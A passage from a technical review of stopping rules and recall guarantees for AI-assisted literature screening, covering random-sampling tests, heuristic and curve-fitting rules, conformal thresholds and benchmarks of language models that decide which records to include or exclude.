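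The test can fail when the missed studies share an unusual feature. Suppose the ten missed records in the running example all describe the treatment by an outdated name, and the ranker puts them all in the last 2,000 places. The team reads from rank 1,500 to rank 5,330 and finds no relevant studies. The software treats these 3,830 records as random draws, *p* falls to 5%, and the team stops, believing that recall is at least 95% when it is 90%. A random sample of that size would miss all ten about once in 400 tries.

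This risk is probably greater for a fixed ranking by a language model than for active learning, which Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested. An active-learning program that finds one of the ten can learn the outdated name and move the others up the list, but a fixed ranking does not change. The order of tied records also matters. If hundreds of records score zero and the software shuffles them, reading through them is random sampling from that group. If the software sorts them by text length, as Sujau's system did, the records with only a title come last, and finding no relevant studies among the long abstracts is poor evidence about the title-only records.

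Other rules make related assumptions. Some older ones stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, and others train a classifier to estimate how many relevant records remain. In *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023) fit a curve to the falling rate at which relevant records turn up and extend it over the unread part of the list. They object that uniform random sampling wastes effort because it ignores the ranking. That is a fair point about effort, but a curve fitted to the top of the list can't reveal a cluster of relevant records at the bottom.

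A compromise is to divide the unread records into bands by score and sample more heavily from the bands where misses seem likely. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the guarantee still holds as long as the team samples every band and adds up the limits for each. The lowest band still needs a fair number of samples because an unusual group of studies would be there.

### Checking more than once

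A 5% error rate applies to a single test, but teams seldom run only one, because a failed check leads to more reading and another check. Commonly, a team draws a random sample of unread records, stops if none are relevant, and otherwise feeds the relevant ones back into the ranker and keeps reading. In the running example, a first check of 500 records finds nothing relevant 55% of the time. If it does find something, it has usually found one of the ten relevant records, and a second check of 500 is slightly more likely to miss the other nine. Unless the ranker finds the rest between checks, about 80% of teams would have stopped by the second check, most of them with nine or ten relevant records unread.

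Lewis and colleagues show the same bias in a simple setting. Every record in a collection is relevant, and the target is 50% recall. Before screening, the team sets aside ten records at random, and it stops as soon as it has found five of them. Average recall is then about 45%, because the team stops the first time its estimate reaches 50%, which can happen by chance before true recall does.

Lewis and colleagues propose fixing the stopping point in advance, with a margin for sampling error. Before screening starts, the review team draws a random sample and sets aside the relevant records in it. The team then reads in any order and stops once it has found a preset number of those records. For 80% recall with 95% confidence and 50 relevant records set aside, that number is 45, or 90% of them, rather than the 40 given by a naive estimate. With 158 set aside it is 135, or 85%, so a larger first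 sample reduces the reading beyond the target. Lewis and colleagues found that this saving usually outweighs the extra work of drawing the larger sample, though less so where relevant records are so rare that each takes hundreds of random draws to find.

A team can also plan its checks and divide the 5% among them. With ten planned checks, each must reach *p* below 0.5%, and the running example needs about 5,550 clean draws instead of 3,830.

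Testing cut-offs in a fixed order avoids that penalty. Suppose the team decides beforehand to consider stopping at rank 1,500, 3,000 or 5,000 of a fixed list. It tests 5,000 first, at the full 5% significance level. If 5,000 passes, it tests 3,000 at the same level, and if that passes, 1,500. It uses the last cut-off that passed before any failure. Recall can only fall or stay the same as the cut-off moves up the list, so the team can choose an inadequate cut-off only if the first inadequate one it tests passes by chance. The probability of that is at most 5%.

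A team still cannot reuse its check sample. If it reads the missed records, rewrites the model's prompt so that they would be kept, and then counts the same sample as evidence for the new prompt, the guarantee no longer holds. The team can use the old sample to guide the redesign, but it needs fresh records to test the new prompt. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen acknowledge that their derivation does not solve the problem of repeated testing. The ranked variant is the more exposed of their two rules because it picks the lowest of many p-values. They argue from their trials that the practical effect is small.

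### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the person reading a sampled record recognises it if it is relevant. If people recognise only 80% of relevant records, some checks will find none even though the sample contains some. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the limit on the missed share by the recognition rate. At 80%, the number of relevant records that might remain after the first check of 500 rises from 49 to a little over 60, and guaranteed recall drops from 65% to about 59%. To use this correction, the team has to know the recognition rate, or at least a safe minimum for it, but few teams measure it.

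When a check of the unread pile includes irrelevant records wrongly kept as relevant, they only make the limit on missed records more cautious. Among the records already found, they inflate estimated recall, because each one counts as a success. A single such mistake can also add a lot of reading if the team must find every record in a preset group of relevant ones. If one of ten records in the group is mislabelled and actually irrelevant, the ranker may correctly put it near the bottom, and the team will read almost the whole list to reach it.

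A check of unread records cannot find a relevant study that a screener has already read and rejected. The "95% recall" in these tests therefore means 95% of the studies the screeners would recognise as relevant.

### Setting a threshold on a model's scores

When a language model scores every record, a team can test the threshold on records already known to be relevant. If a threshold loses 5% of relevant records, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ones all score above it is 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8%. So if all 59 do score above it, the team can be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. Showing 99% recall with the same confidence takes 299 relevant records without a miss. For 95% recall, the team needs 93 relevant records if it allows one miss and 124 if it allows two. The same calculation holds if the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among its 59 records.

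All 59 records must be *relevant* ones. The same numbers appear in tables for checking unread records, but there they justify a much weaker conclusion. If a check of 299 unread records finds no relevant ones, it shows only that at most 1% of the unread pile is relevant. In the running example, that pile could still contain up to 85 relevant records, and recall could be as low as 51%.

Finding 59 relevant records at random is the hard part, because at a prevalence of 1% the team in the running example would have to read roughly 5,800 of its 10,000 records. The team can't use the relevant records from the top of the ranked list instead, because it found them by their high scores. It also can't use relevant records from an earlier review, because the criteria and vocabulary differ. A team that wants to use one threshold across reviews should count reviews, rather than records, as its sample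 size, because the records within a review tend to be found or missed together.

Conformal methods, a general family of statistical tools, use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever model produced the scores. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the new cases must behave like further random draws from the same source as the labelled ones. Several recent papers apply these methods to language models, though not to literature screening.

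The closest paper in form is *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), which sets a threshold for detecting false answers by a language model. To guarantee recall, it calibrates only on answers known to be false, just as a review team would calibrate only on relevant records. But it guarantees only average recall, which is easier than guaranteeing recall in a single review. Setting the threshold at the lowest score among 19 relevant records gives 95% recall on average, but any one team that did this would have a 38% chance of recall below 95%. A team with a single review to finish would want the stricter guarantee, which takes 59 records.

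*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) does aim for a guarantee that holds with high probability. It tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, as in the cut-off example above. Its standard formula requires many labelled cases when error rates are low. If no errors were found, it would need 738 labelled cases to support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, whereas the exact calculation would need 59.

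A language model's scores can be too coarse to set a stopping threshold precisely. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested language models that gave only 10 or 11 different scores, and with so few, lowering the threshold by one step can add a great many records at once. The paper covers email filtering, where blocking a legitimate message is the more serious error, so its guarantee limits false alarms but does not protect recall. With GPT-4o held to a 1% false-alarm rate, recall was 56%. Averaging three runs of the model produced finer scores and raised recall to 73%. Averaging might also help with screening, but nobody has shown that it does, and *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* observes that studies of language-model screening often lack any principled handling of uncertainty.

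### Weighing the cost of reading

A recall target gives every relevant record equal weight. But a review is meant to inform a decision, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping when further reading is unlikely to improve that decision enough to justify the effort.

Their example is whether to adopt a diagnostic test, which is worth adopting if it detects more than 75% of people with the disease. Let *b* be the probability that it does, given the studies found so far. Adopting a good test brings a benefit *B*, and rejecting it a loss *L*<sub>g</sub>. Rejecting a bad test brings a gain *G*, and adopting it a loss *L*<sub>r</sub>. If somebody could reveal the truth, the decision would improve on average by

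$$\text{EVPI} = \min\big(b\,(B+L_g),\; (1-b)\,(G+L_r)\big)$$

This is the expected value of perfect information: the chance that the better-looking choice is wrong, multiplied by what the mistake costs. One more record can't be worth more than that, and it is worth nothing unless it contains usable data. With ρ as the probability that it does, and *c* as the cost of reading it, the team continues as long as

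$$\rho \times \text{EVPI} > c$$

In one of their settings, *B* + *L*<sub>g</sub> and *G* + *L*<sub>r</sub> are both 0.5 and reading a record costs 0.0001. A team that is undecided about whether the test is good enough (*b* = 0.5) should keep reading while the next record has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of containing usable data. A team that is 95% sure should stop once the chance drops below 1 in 250. In the unread part of the running example, one record in 850 is relevant. If every relevant record had usable data and the relevant records were evenly spread, the undecided team would keep reading and the confident team would stop.

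To apply the rule, the software estimates *b* by pooling the studies found so far, and ρ by comparing ranking scores with results from earlier reviews. In this setting, the best of three versions stopped after 621 records on average and found 39% of the relevant ones, but its decision matched the one based on the full evidence in 88% of cases.

The weak point is *b*. Pooling accounts for chance differences between studies but not for a ranker that favours one kind of study. If the low-ranked studies come from different hospitals and show worse results, the team can be confident in a wrong result and stop screening because of that confidence. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a simpler rule with the same problem. Under this rule, screening stops the first time the 95% confidence interval around the pooled result lies entirely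 on one side of the decision threshold. The software recalculates the interval after every relevant study, so this is again repeated testing, and the chance of a misleading stop is more than 5%.

In the setting above, a right decision is worth 0.5 more than a wrong one, which equals the penalty for reading 5,000 records. At the 30 seconds per abstract that Godhwani and Benrimoh estimate, reading that many would take one person about 42 hours. This was the lowest reading penalty that Fletcher and Stevenson tested, but few people would treat a mistake about a widely used medical test as no worse than 42 hours of reading. If the mistake counted a thousand times as much, the undecided team would have to keep reading until the chance of usable data in the next record fell below one in 2.5 million. For a list of 10,000 records, that probably means reading all of it.

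## Tests of stopping rules on completed reviews

Researchers test stopping rules by replaying completed reviews. They hide the original decisions and run the ranking software as if the review were new. Each time the software puts forward a record, they reveal the team's decision, and the software learns from it. When the rule signals a stop, they note the recall and the share of records still unread. Nobody has to screen the records again, so researchers can repeat the replay from many starting points.

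A stopping rule is reliable if it stops too early no more often than its stated confidence level allows. A rule designed to reach 95% recall with 95% confidence may fall short of that recall in at most one replay out of 20. Average recall is a poor guide to reliability, because a rule that finds every relevant record in nine reviews but only half of them in the tenth review still averages 95%.

### Twenty-one reviews, replayed 100 times each

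Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested their statistical rules against two older ones, with a recall target of 95%. They used 17 medical reviews and four from computer science, each with between 284 and 8,911 records, of which 1% to 35% were relevant. They do not specify whether "relevant" means kept after abstract screening or included in the final review, though a share as high as 35% suggests the former.

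Each replay began with 200 random records. The software then presented 20 at a time and retrained after every batch. It used a support vector machine, a simple classifier from the 1990s, with the words and word pairs in each abstract as input.

| Rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Average work saved |
|---|---|---|
| Random-sampling test | 3.29% | 15% |
| Ranked variant of that test | 0.95% | 17% |
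| Total estimated from a first sample | 39.67% | most often 0% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |

Savings of 15 to 17% are modest, partly because of the choice of reviews and software. More than half of the reviews had fewer than 1,350 records, and in the smallest one the opening sample took up 70% of the list. In two reviews, on statins and triptans, the classifier ranked records so poorly that only about a fifth were left to screen when recall reached 95%, so no stopping rule could have saved much more than that without missing the target.

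The 3.29% miss rate gives limited reassurance about repeated testing, a problem that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen left unsolved in their derivation. In some runs, recall had already reached 95% when random sampling began, so stopping could not miss the target. If that was true of half the runs, the miss rate among the others would be about 6.6%, above the promised 5%. The published figure does not separate the two groups.

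The ranked variant failed in 0.95% of 2,100 runs, or 20 runs. These failures could be spread over many reviews, or they could all come from one, in which case the variant failed in a fifth of that review's 100 replays. This matters because the variant's safety depends on how the ranker orders the records, and replays of the same review share much the same difficulties.

A miss rate also doesn't distinguish 94% recall from 60% recall if both miss the target. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) replayed the Callaghan and Müller-Hansen rule 15 times per dataset and graded the failures by size, counting a shortfall of less than one percentage point as minor.

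### Fifty irrelevant records in a row

Many teams stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row because the rule requires no statistics. *FAST²* (2017) credits the limit of 50 records to a software engineering study by Ros and colleagues. The active-learning program ASReview now has such a rule built in. *ASReview LAB v.2* explains that the user sets the limit as a number or a percentage of the records, and a counter rises with each irrelevant record and returns to zero at each relevant one. When the counter reaches the limit, the program suggests reading 20 more records, switching to another model or finishing.

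In the running example, a run of 50 irrelevant records could easily occur by chance. If the 90 relevant records that the team found had been spread at random over the first 1,500, such a run would have occurred after about 350 records on average, when the team had found only about 21 relevant ones. Real rankings delay the first long run because they place relevant records near the top. Further down, though, the gaps between relevant records widen well before the last one is reached.

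The right length for the run depends on how common relevant records are, which the team doesn't know. If 30% of the unread records were relevant, a random 50 would contain none about once in 50 million tries, so a run of 50 would be overwhelming evidence that the share had dropped. If 1% were relevant, a random 50 would contain none 60% of the time. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen found that a run of 200 was also unreliable.

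Other heuristics have the same weakness. The knee method plots the number of relevant records found against the number read and locates the bend where relevant records become scarce. It stops when the ratio of the slope before the bend to the slope after it reaches a threshold. Fletcher and Stevenson tried two settings on 135 clinical questions from reviews of diagnostic tests, counting a record as relevant if it held usable data for the question. With a threshold of 2, the method found 91% of the relevant records on average and saved 75% of the reading. With a threshold that adjusts to the number of relevant records found, it found all of them but saved only 8% of the reading, because it stopped before the end for 17% of the questions.

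The adjusting version is so cautious because it requires a very sharp bend when the team has found few relevant records. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula, under which a team that has found 20 relevant records needs a ratio of 136. The required ratio drops to 6 only once the team has found 150. To choose between the two settings, a team would need to know roughly how many relevant records its review has, which it is still trying to find out.

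The target method requires more reading but depends less on such guesses. The team samples at random until it has a few relevant records, then screens in ranked order until it has found all of them again. In Fletcher and Stevenson's test, a set of three relevant records gave 99.9% recall on average and saved 49% of the reading, while a set of five gave the same recall and saved 33%. Neither set is large enough for a guarantee at a high target. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam give a calculation in which 90% recall with 95% confidence requires a set of 30 relevant records.

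There is still a reasonable case for heuristic stopping rules. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's replays, stopping after 50 irrelevant records reached 95% recall in 61% of runs and saved more than twice as much work as either statistical test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) found that estimates from a random sample were much more accurate than heuristics, but that sampling usually increased the total work. For a quick survey, where one missed paper matters little, a team may prefer to save time. Callaghan and colleagues accept that rapid reviews may stop for practical reasons, provided the team explains the decision and assesses the risk of missing papers.

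*TiAb Review Plugin* offers both the statistical test and the rule of stopping after a run of irrelevant records in one browser tool, so ease of use is now a weaker reason to choose one over the other.

### The SAFE procedure

*The SAFE procedure* (Boetje and van de Schoot, 2024) combines several heuristics in four phases. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review that catalogued risks from artificial intelligence, shows how the first three work. The team labelled a random 1% of its search results (264 records) to train the software. Two reviewers then screened independently with active learning until they met the stopping rule. Next they switched to a different model and screened to a second stopping point, in case the first model had ranked some relevant papers too low. The fourth phase is a check for missed studies after screening ends.

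The stopping rule in SAFE typically requires reviewers to screen a minimum share of the list and see a run of irrelevant records before they stop. The minimum share guards against stopping at a run that occurs by chance early in the list.

No published replay appears to have measured how often the full procedure misses a recall target. Teams also adapt the phases, so a miss rate measured for one version might not apply to another. *Changing organizational culture in community sport* started with 50 deliberately chosen records instead of a random sample. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, a test on a dementia-care review, used only the starting step and the stopping rule.

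### Estimating how many relevant records are left

A more ambitious group of rules uses the pattern of finds to estimate how many relevant records remain unread. The simplest, which Howard and colleagues built into the proprietary program SWIFT-Active Screener, counts the irrelevant records the team has read since, say, the second-last relevant one. It uses that count to estimate how often relevant records occur, then applies that rate to the unread records.

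Suppose the team in the running example, with 90 relevant records found and 8,500 records unread, had to read 400 records to find the last two relevant ones. At that rate of one in 200, about 42 of the unread records would be relevant, giving an estimated recall of 68%. If the same two finds had by chance fallen within 200 records, the estimate would be 51%, and if they had been spread over 800, it would be 81%. All three estimates are below the true 90% because relevant records become rarer further down the list. Basing the rate on more finds reduces the effect of chance, but it also includes an earlier part of the list where relevant records were more common, which lowers the estimate further.

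Callaghan and Müller-Hansen object that this method comes with no measure of its uncertainty. Howard's team reported that it tended to err on the cautious side in example datasets, but the method does not guarantee this. The team also did not publish the code or the formula for the rate. The ranked variant of the hypergeometric test works similarly, so its 0.95% miss rate is the nearest independent evidence on this approach.

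Bron and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. Four classifiers and a random picker search the same records independently, and the software counts how many relevant records only one of the five has found (*f*<sub>1</sub>) and how many exactly two have found (*f*<sub>2</sub>). If most finds are still unique to one searcher, many more relevant records probably remain. With *n* relevant records found so far, the estimated total is

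$$\hat{N} = n + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In one example, the searchers have found 92 relevant records, 40 of them once and 33 twice. These counts give an estimate of 116 relevant records in total, with a 95% confidence interval of 103 to 145. The true total is 120. A cautious team would use the upper limit of 145 and estimate its recall at 63%, when it was actually 77%.

Bron and colleagues replayed the rule on 94 datasets, from 30 starting points each, and report that it performed well on several of them. The formula gives a lower bound when some records are harder to find than others, so a team that relies on the central estimate may stop too soon. All four classifiers also use the same word statistics, so an abstract with unusual vocabulary may rank low with every one.

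### Curves fitted to the list

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's point-process rule models how relevant records thin out down the list. The software waits until the team has found enough relevant records, up to 20, and fits a curve to how often they have appeared. In one version the curve is hyperbolic, a shape that petroleum engineers use for the falling output of oil wells. If λ(*x*) is the expected rate of relevant records at rank *x*, the expected number left after rank *k* in a list of *N* is

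$$\Lambda = \int_k^N \lambda(x)\,dx, \qquad \lambda(x) = \frac{a}{(1+bcx)^{1/b}}$$

The software finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best match the part of the list already read. It treats the number of relevant records left as a Poisson variable, the standard model for counts of rare events, and uses a high estimate of that number. The team stops if the relevant records found so far reach the target share of the estimated total. Otherwise, the team reads another 2.5% of the list and the software fits the curve again.

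Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a neural network on finished reviews to choose between stopping and continuing after each 1% of the list. During training, the network earned a growing reward until recall reached the target, then lost reward for reading further. The researchers could change the shape of the reward to favour either recall or saving work.

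Both studies used about 30 medical reviews from each year of a public competition held in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and both ranked the records by active learning. The table gives results for a 90% recall target, in order of year.

| Rule | Reviews that reached 90% recall | Average share of records read |
|---|---|---|
| Point process, hyperbolic curve | 90%, 83%, 97% | 15%, 14%, 21% |
| Point process, power-law curve | 100%, 100%, 100% | 28%, 29%, 28% |
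| Neural network, balanced reward | 77%, 70%, 70% | 7%, 7%, 6% |
| Neural network, reward favouring recall | 87%, 83%, 90% | 13%, 16%, 15% |
| Perfect knowledge of where to stop | 100%, 100%, 100% | 6%, 7%, 7% |

The balanced network came very close to the ideal amount of reading, but it fell short of the target in almost three out of ten reviews, since a rule designed to meet the target exactly will often end up just below it.

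The hyperbolic rule was also unreliable. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam set its confidence level to 95%, but it reached the target in at least 95% of reviews in only one of the three years. Changing the confidence level had little effect. On the 2017 reviews, lowering it from 80% to 20% reduced the share that reached the target from 90% to 87%. The researchers warn against reading the confidence level as a probability of success.

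Average recall with the hyperbolic curve was 95.5% on the 2017 reviews, well above the target, but the standard deviation was 12 percentage points. In the three reviews that fell short, the last relevant records came after long stretches of irrelevant ones, so the software underestimated how many relevant records remained. The power-law curve gave more cautious stopping points and reached the target in all 91 reviews, but it required about twice as much reading for the reviews from the first two years.

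Those results depended on a good ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam also ran the rules on 40 rankings that competitors had submitted in 2017 and 2018, some of them experimental. Averaged over these rankings, the hyperbolic version reached 90% recall in only 35% of the 2017 reviews and 25% of the 2018 reviews, while the power-law version reached it in 84% and 76%. On the 2017 reviews, the hyperbolic rule stopped after 31% of the list on average, whereas a team with perfect knowledge would have had to read 47%.

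### Language-model rankings and the elbow

No published study appears to have tested these recall-based stopping rules on rankings by large language models. Recent studies still use older rankers. Fletcher and Stevenson ranked records by keyword matching in their work on decision-based stopping, and caution that stronger or different rankers may change the results.

The results on mixed rankings give a rough idea of how the stopping rules would perform on a language model's ranking. On one medical collection, the language-model system LGAR placed 88% of relevant records in the top fifth of its lists, so reviewers would have to read slightly more than a fifth of the records to find 90% of the relevant ones. Active learning required reading 6 to 7% in the table, and the average competition entry required 47%. On LGAR's lists, the curve-fitting rules would therefore probably miss the target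 more often than the table shows, but less often than they did on the competitors' rankings.

Tied scores cause a problem that older rankings rarely have. If thousands of records share the lowest score and the software shuffles them, relevant ones turn up at a steady rate throughout that block, but the fitted curves predict a decline. The random-sampling test avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any ranking.

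*Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* set its cut-off at the "elbow" where the language-model scores begin to drop, without a recall-based rule. This kept 569 papers and excluded 2,664. To check the result, people judged 193 papers from each group, and the reported recall was 91%.

That figure is the recall within the sample, and it overstates recall for the whole list. The sample took the same number of papers from each pile, although the excluded pile was nearly five times as large, so each missed paper in the sample represents nearly five times as many papers as each found one. The published precision and recall imply that people judged 180 of the sampled inclusions and 18 of the sampled exclusions relevant. Scaled up to the full piles, that is about 531 relevant papers kept and 248 lost, a recall of 68%. Allowing for chance in the sample of exclusions, recall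 could be anywhere from about 58% to 78%.

An elbow in the scores shows where the models' confidence drops, which may not be where the relevant papers end. Only about 400 papers had probabilities between 0.25 and 0.90. At 30 seconds per abstract, one person could have read them in a little over three hours and found out whether most of the missed papers were just below the cut-off.

### What replay cannot show

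A replay treats the original team's decisions as correct. If that team rejected a relevant study, the replay counts it as irrelevant and does not penalise a rule for stopping before reaching it. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam point out that people's judgements of relevance are known to be inconsistent, and that stopping decisions may rest on only a few relevant records. In a live review, keeping one irrelevant record by mistake resets a run of 49 irrelevant records to zero, and rejecting a relevant one by mistake lets the run continue.

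The recorded decisions are also more consistent than those a team makes while screening, because they usually date from after the screeners had settled their disagreements. If a test counts only the studies in the finished review as relevant, the software learns from judgements that people could make only after reading the full text. A live screener sees just the abstract, and may still be working out how to apply the criteria during the first few hundred records, when the software learns the most.

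Screening the records again avoids part of this problem. In the dementia-care test, however, the person who rescreened them had also done most of the original screening, and would probably match the old decisions better than a newcomer would.

Finally, researchers can test stopping rules only on reviews whose screening records they can get. König and colleagues (2024) sought data from 180 meta-analyses to compare stopping rules in psychology and obtained data from 21, according to *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening*, which reused their data. Teams that keep complete screening records and share them may also screen more carefully than most. König and colleagues also required at least 1,000 abstracts per review, with at least 50 kept after abstract screening. Their comparison therefore leaves out reviews with about 20 relevant records. In those reviews, the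 random-sampling test requires reading nearly all the unread records, so a rule that requires less reading would be most tempting.

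## Benchmarks of models that decide include or exclude

When a language model decides whether to keep each record, the team needs no stopping rule, and recall depends entirely on the model's decisions. Researchers measure recall by having the model screen the records from a finished review and comparing its decisions with the review team's. Models found every relevant study in some of these benchmarks and missed more than half in others, and some models did both.

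### Models that found nearly everything

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. The researchers repeated the reviews' searches and dropped records without abstracts, which left 119,695. They counted a record as relevant if the finished review had included it. The first round used 800 records, made up of every relevant record and 23 random irrelevant ones from each review. Each model screened this set with six prompts. One prompt showed only the title, and the other five increasingly favoured inclusion. Three researchers screened the same 800 records.

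The best of the three human screeners reached a recall of 77.5%, while GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt reached 100%. A different model had the highest precision, at 92.7%, compared with 91.1% for the most precise person. The comparison favours the models, though, because the researchers could choose the best of several prompts afterwards, and most of those prompts encouraged inclusion. The people had only the criteria to work from and were not experts in the 23 subjects they screened.

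The only relevant records in the full set of 119,695 are the 271 that were also in the small set, alongside 529 irrelevant ones (23 from each of 23 reviews). The larger round therefore measured recall on the same relevant records the researchers had used to choose each model's prompt. Recall ranged from 75.6% to 100% across five models. The larger round did test precision, which fell to between 0.4% and 9.6% because relevant records make up 34% of the small set and 0.23% of the full one.

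Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, cite a better-balanced result from Cao and colleagues (2025). Cao's team tuned prompts for GPT-4 Turbo on part of a collection of 48,425 records from ten reviews and tested them on the rest. Recall averaged 97.7% and specificity 85.2%. In the running example, with 100 relevant records among 10,000, a model with these rates would find about 98 and leave people about 1,560 records to read. As with stopping rules, an average over ten reviews can hide poor performance on one of them.

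Small, cheap models can also do well. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) tested three in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B rated records from 0 to 100 for three reviews, on vaccine literacy, a drug-resistant bacterium and vitamins for COVID-19. GPT-4o mini cost at most $1.93 per review, and the other two ran free on a local computer. When the researchers kept every record that at least two models rated 50 or higher, they kept all 80 studies in the finished reviews and excluded 67% to 91% of the other records. The smallest review included only 18 studies, and finding all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall of 85%.

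The same ratings show how hard it is to choose a threshold in advance. Llama's best threshold, worked out afterwards, was 65 for the vaccine literacy review, 97 for the bacterium review and 55 for the vitamins review. On the bacterium review, Llama rated so many records highly that thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 gave almost the same result, each keeping about 87% of the irrelevant records. Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem for zero-shot screening by calibration, setting the threshold at the score that reaches a chosen recall on records with known answers. This works to the extent that the new review resembles the ones those records came from.

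Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025), in *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, tested models on 16,669 records from five clinical questions in a Japanese sepsis guideline. Only 41 of these records were in the guideline's evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found all 41, Llama 3.3 70B found 39 and GPT-4o found 37. Gemini and Claude also kept more irrelevant records than the other two, with specificities of 85% and 80%, compared with 97% for GPT-4o.

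In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of five reviews from their own department. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the relevant records in every review. Qwen 2.5, prompted the same way, found 77% to 89%.

### Models that missed half

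The benchmark *SESR-Eval* covers 24 software engineering reviews with 34,528 records, of which 4,197 are relevant. It tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Ministral 8B. None reached the paper's threshold for a useful model, 95% recall with about 50% precision. GPT-4o had the highest recall of the seven larger models, 66%, with 40% precision. Ministral 8B found practically all the relevant records, but only because it included almost every record.

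The same group repeated the test with eight newer models. Four came from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 Beta) and four from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). To limit costs, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, ran most of these models only on a sample of 1,726 records, about 360 of them relevant. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no better than chance:

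$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of relevant records that the model kept and excluded, respectively, and *FP* and *TN* are the same counts for irrelevant records.

The coefficient averaged over reviews rose from 0.347 for seven of the older models to 0.365 for the eight newer ones, while the coefficient pooled over all records fell from 0.433 to 0.412. Both changes are small, but the newer models missed an average of 59% of relevant records, compared with 49% for the older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest coefficient of any model but missed 221 relevant records, compared with 128 for GPT-4o, which is two years older.

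The newer models were stricter. Their average precision rose from 58% to 64%, while their recall fell from 51% to 41%. This may reflect a change in their threshold for inclusion more than in their ability to tell relevant records from irrelevant ones, since the comparison uses only yes-or-no answers to a prompt from 2025. A lower threshold on the newer models' scores might have restored their recall at a similar precision. Six of the eight also ran at a low reasoning setting, although the group had earlier found that more reasoning made little difference.

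The newest models in these benchmarks from the three leading American companies are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the benchmarks includes the strongest public models at the end of 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4).

Adam and colleagues wrote 515 prompts and ran each one on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, for four medical reviews. Recall averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and specificity averaged under 40%. Half of the runs gave the models only titles. In the runs that included abstracts, recall averaged 86.6%.

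The prompt with the best recall, 98.8%, was a single sentence telling the model that it was a world-class clinical researcher. It contained no criteria, and the models given it excluded under 9% of the irrelevant records. Prompts that included the review's criteria had a lower average recall than prompts with no information about the review (80% against 85%), but their specificity was almost twice as high (53% against 28%). The criteria led the models to exclude more records, including some relevant studies.

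The table shows the average number of relevant records per review in each test. The recall ranges span the models tested and, for Looareesuwan and colleagues, also the reviews.

| Test | What counted as relevant | Relevant records per review | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues, full set | In the finished review | 12 | 76–100% |
| Sciurti and colleagues, majority vote | In the finished review | 27 | 100% |
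| Oami and colleagues | In the finished review | 8 | 90–100% |
| Looareesuwan and colleagues | In the finished review | 36 | 77–100% |
| Adam and colleagues | In the finished review | 15 | 84% on average |
| *SESR-Eval*, seven larger models | Kept after abstract screening | 175 | 42–66% |
| Huotala and colleagues, newer models | Kept after abstract screening | 15 | 33–48% |

With so few relevant records, a single miss can change recall a lot. One of the reviews that Adam and colleagues used had ten relevant records, so each miss lowered recall by ten percentage points. Small numbers can also distort averages. Oami and colleagues report a pooled recall of 94% for the two models that found all 41 relevant records, probably because their statistical method adjusts groups that have no misses.

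### Why the results differ

All the high figures in the table use the easier reference standard, the finished review. GPT-4o's results in the sepsis test give a rough idea of how much this matters, since its pooled recall was 85% against the finished review and 75% against the abstract decisions. The 75% is still higher than the 66% it achieved in *SESR-Eval* under the abstract standard, so something else about the software engineering reviews must have made them harder.

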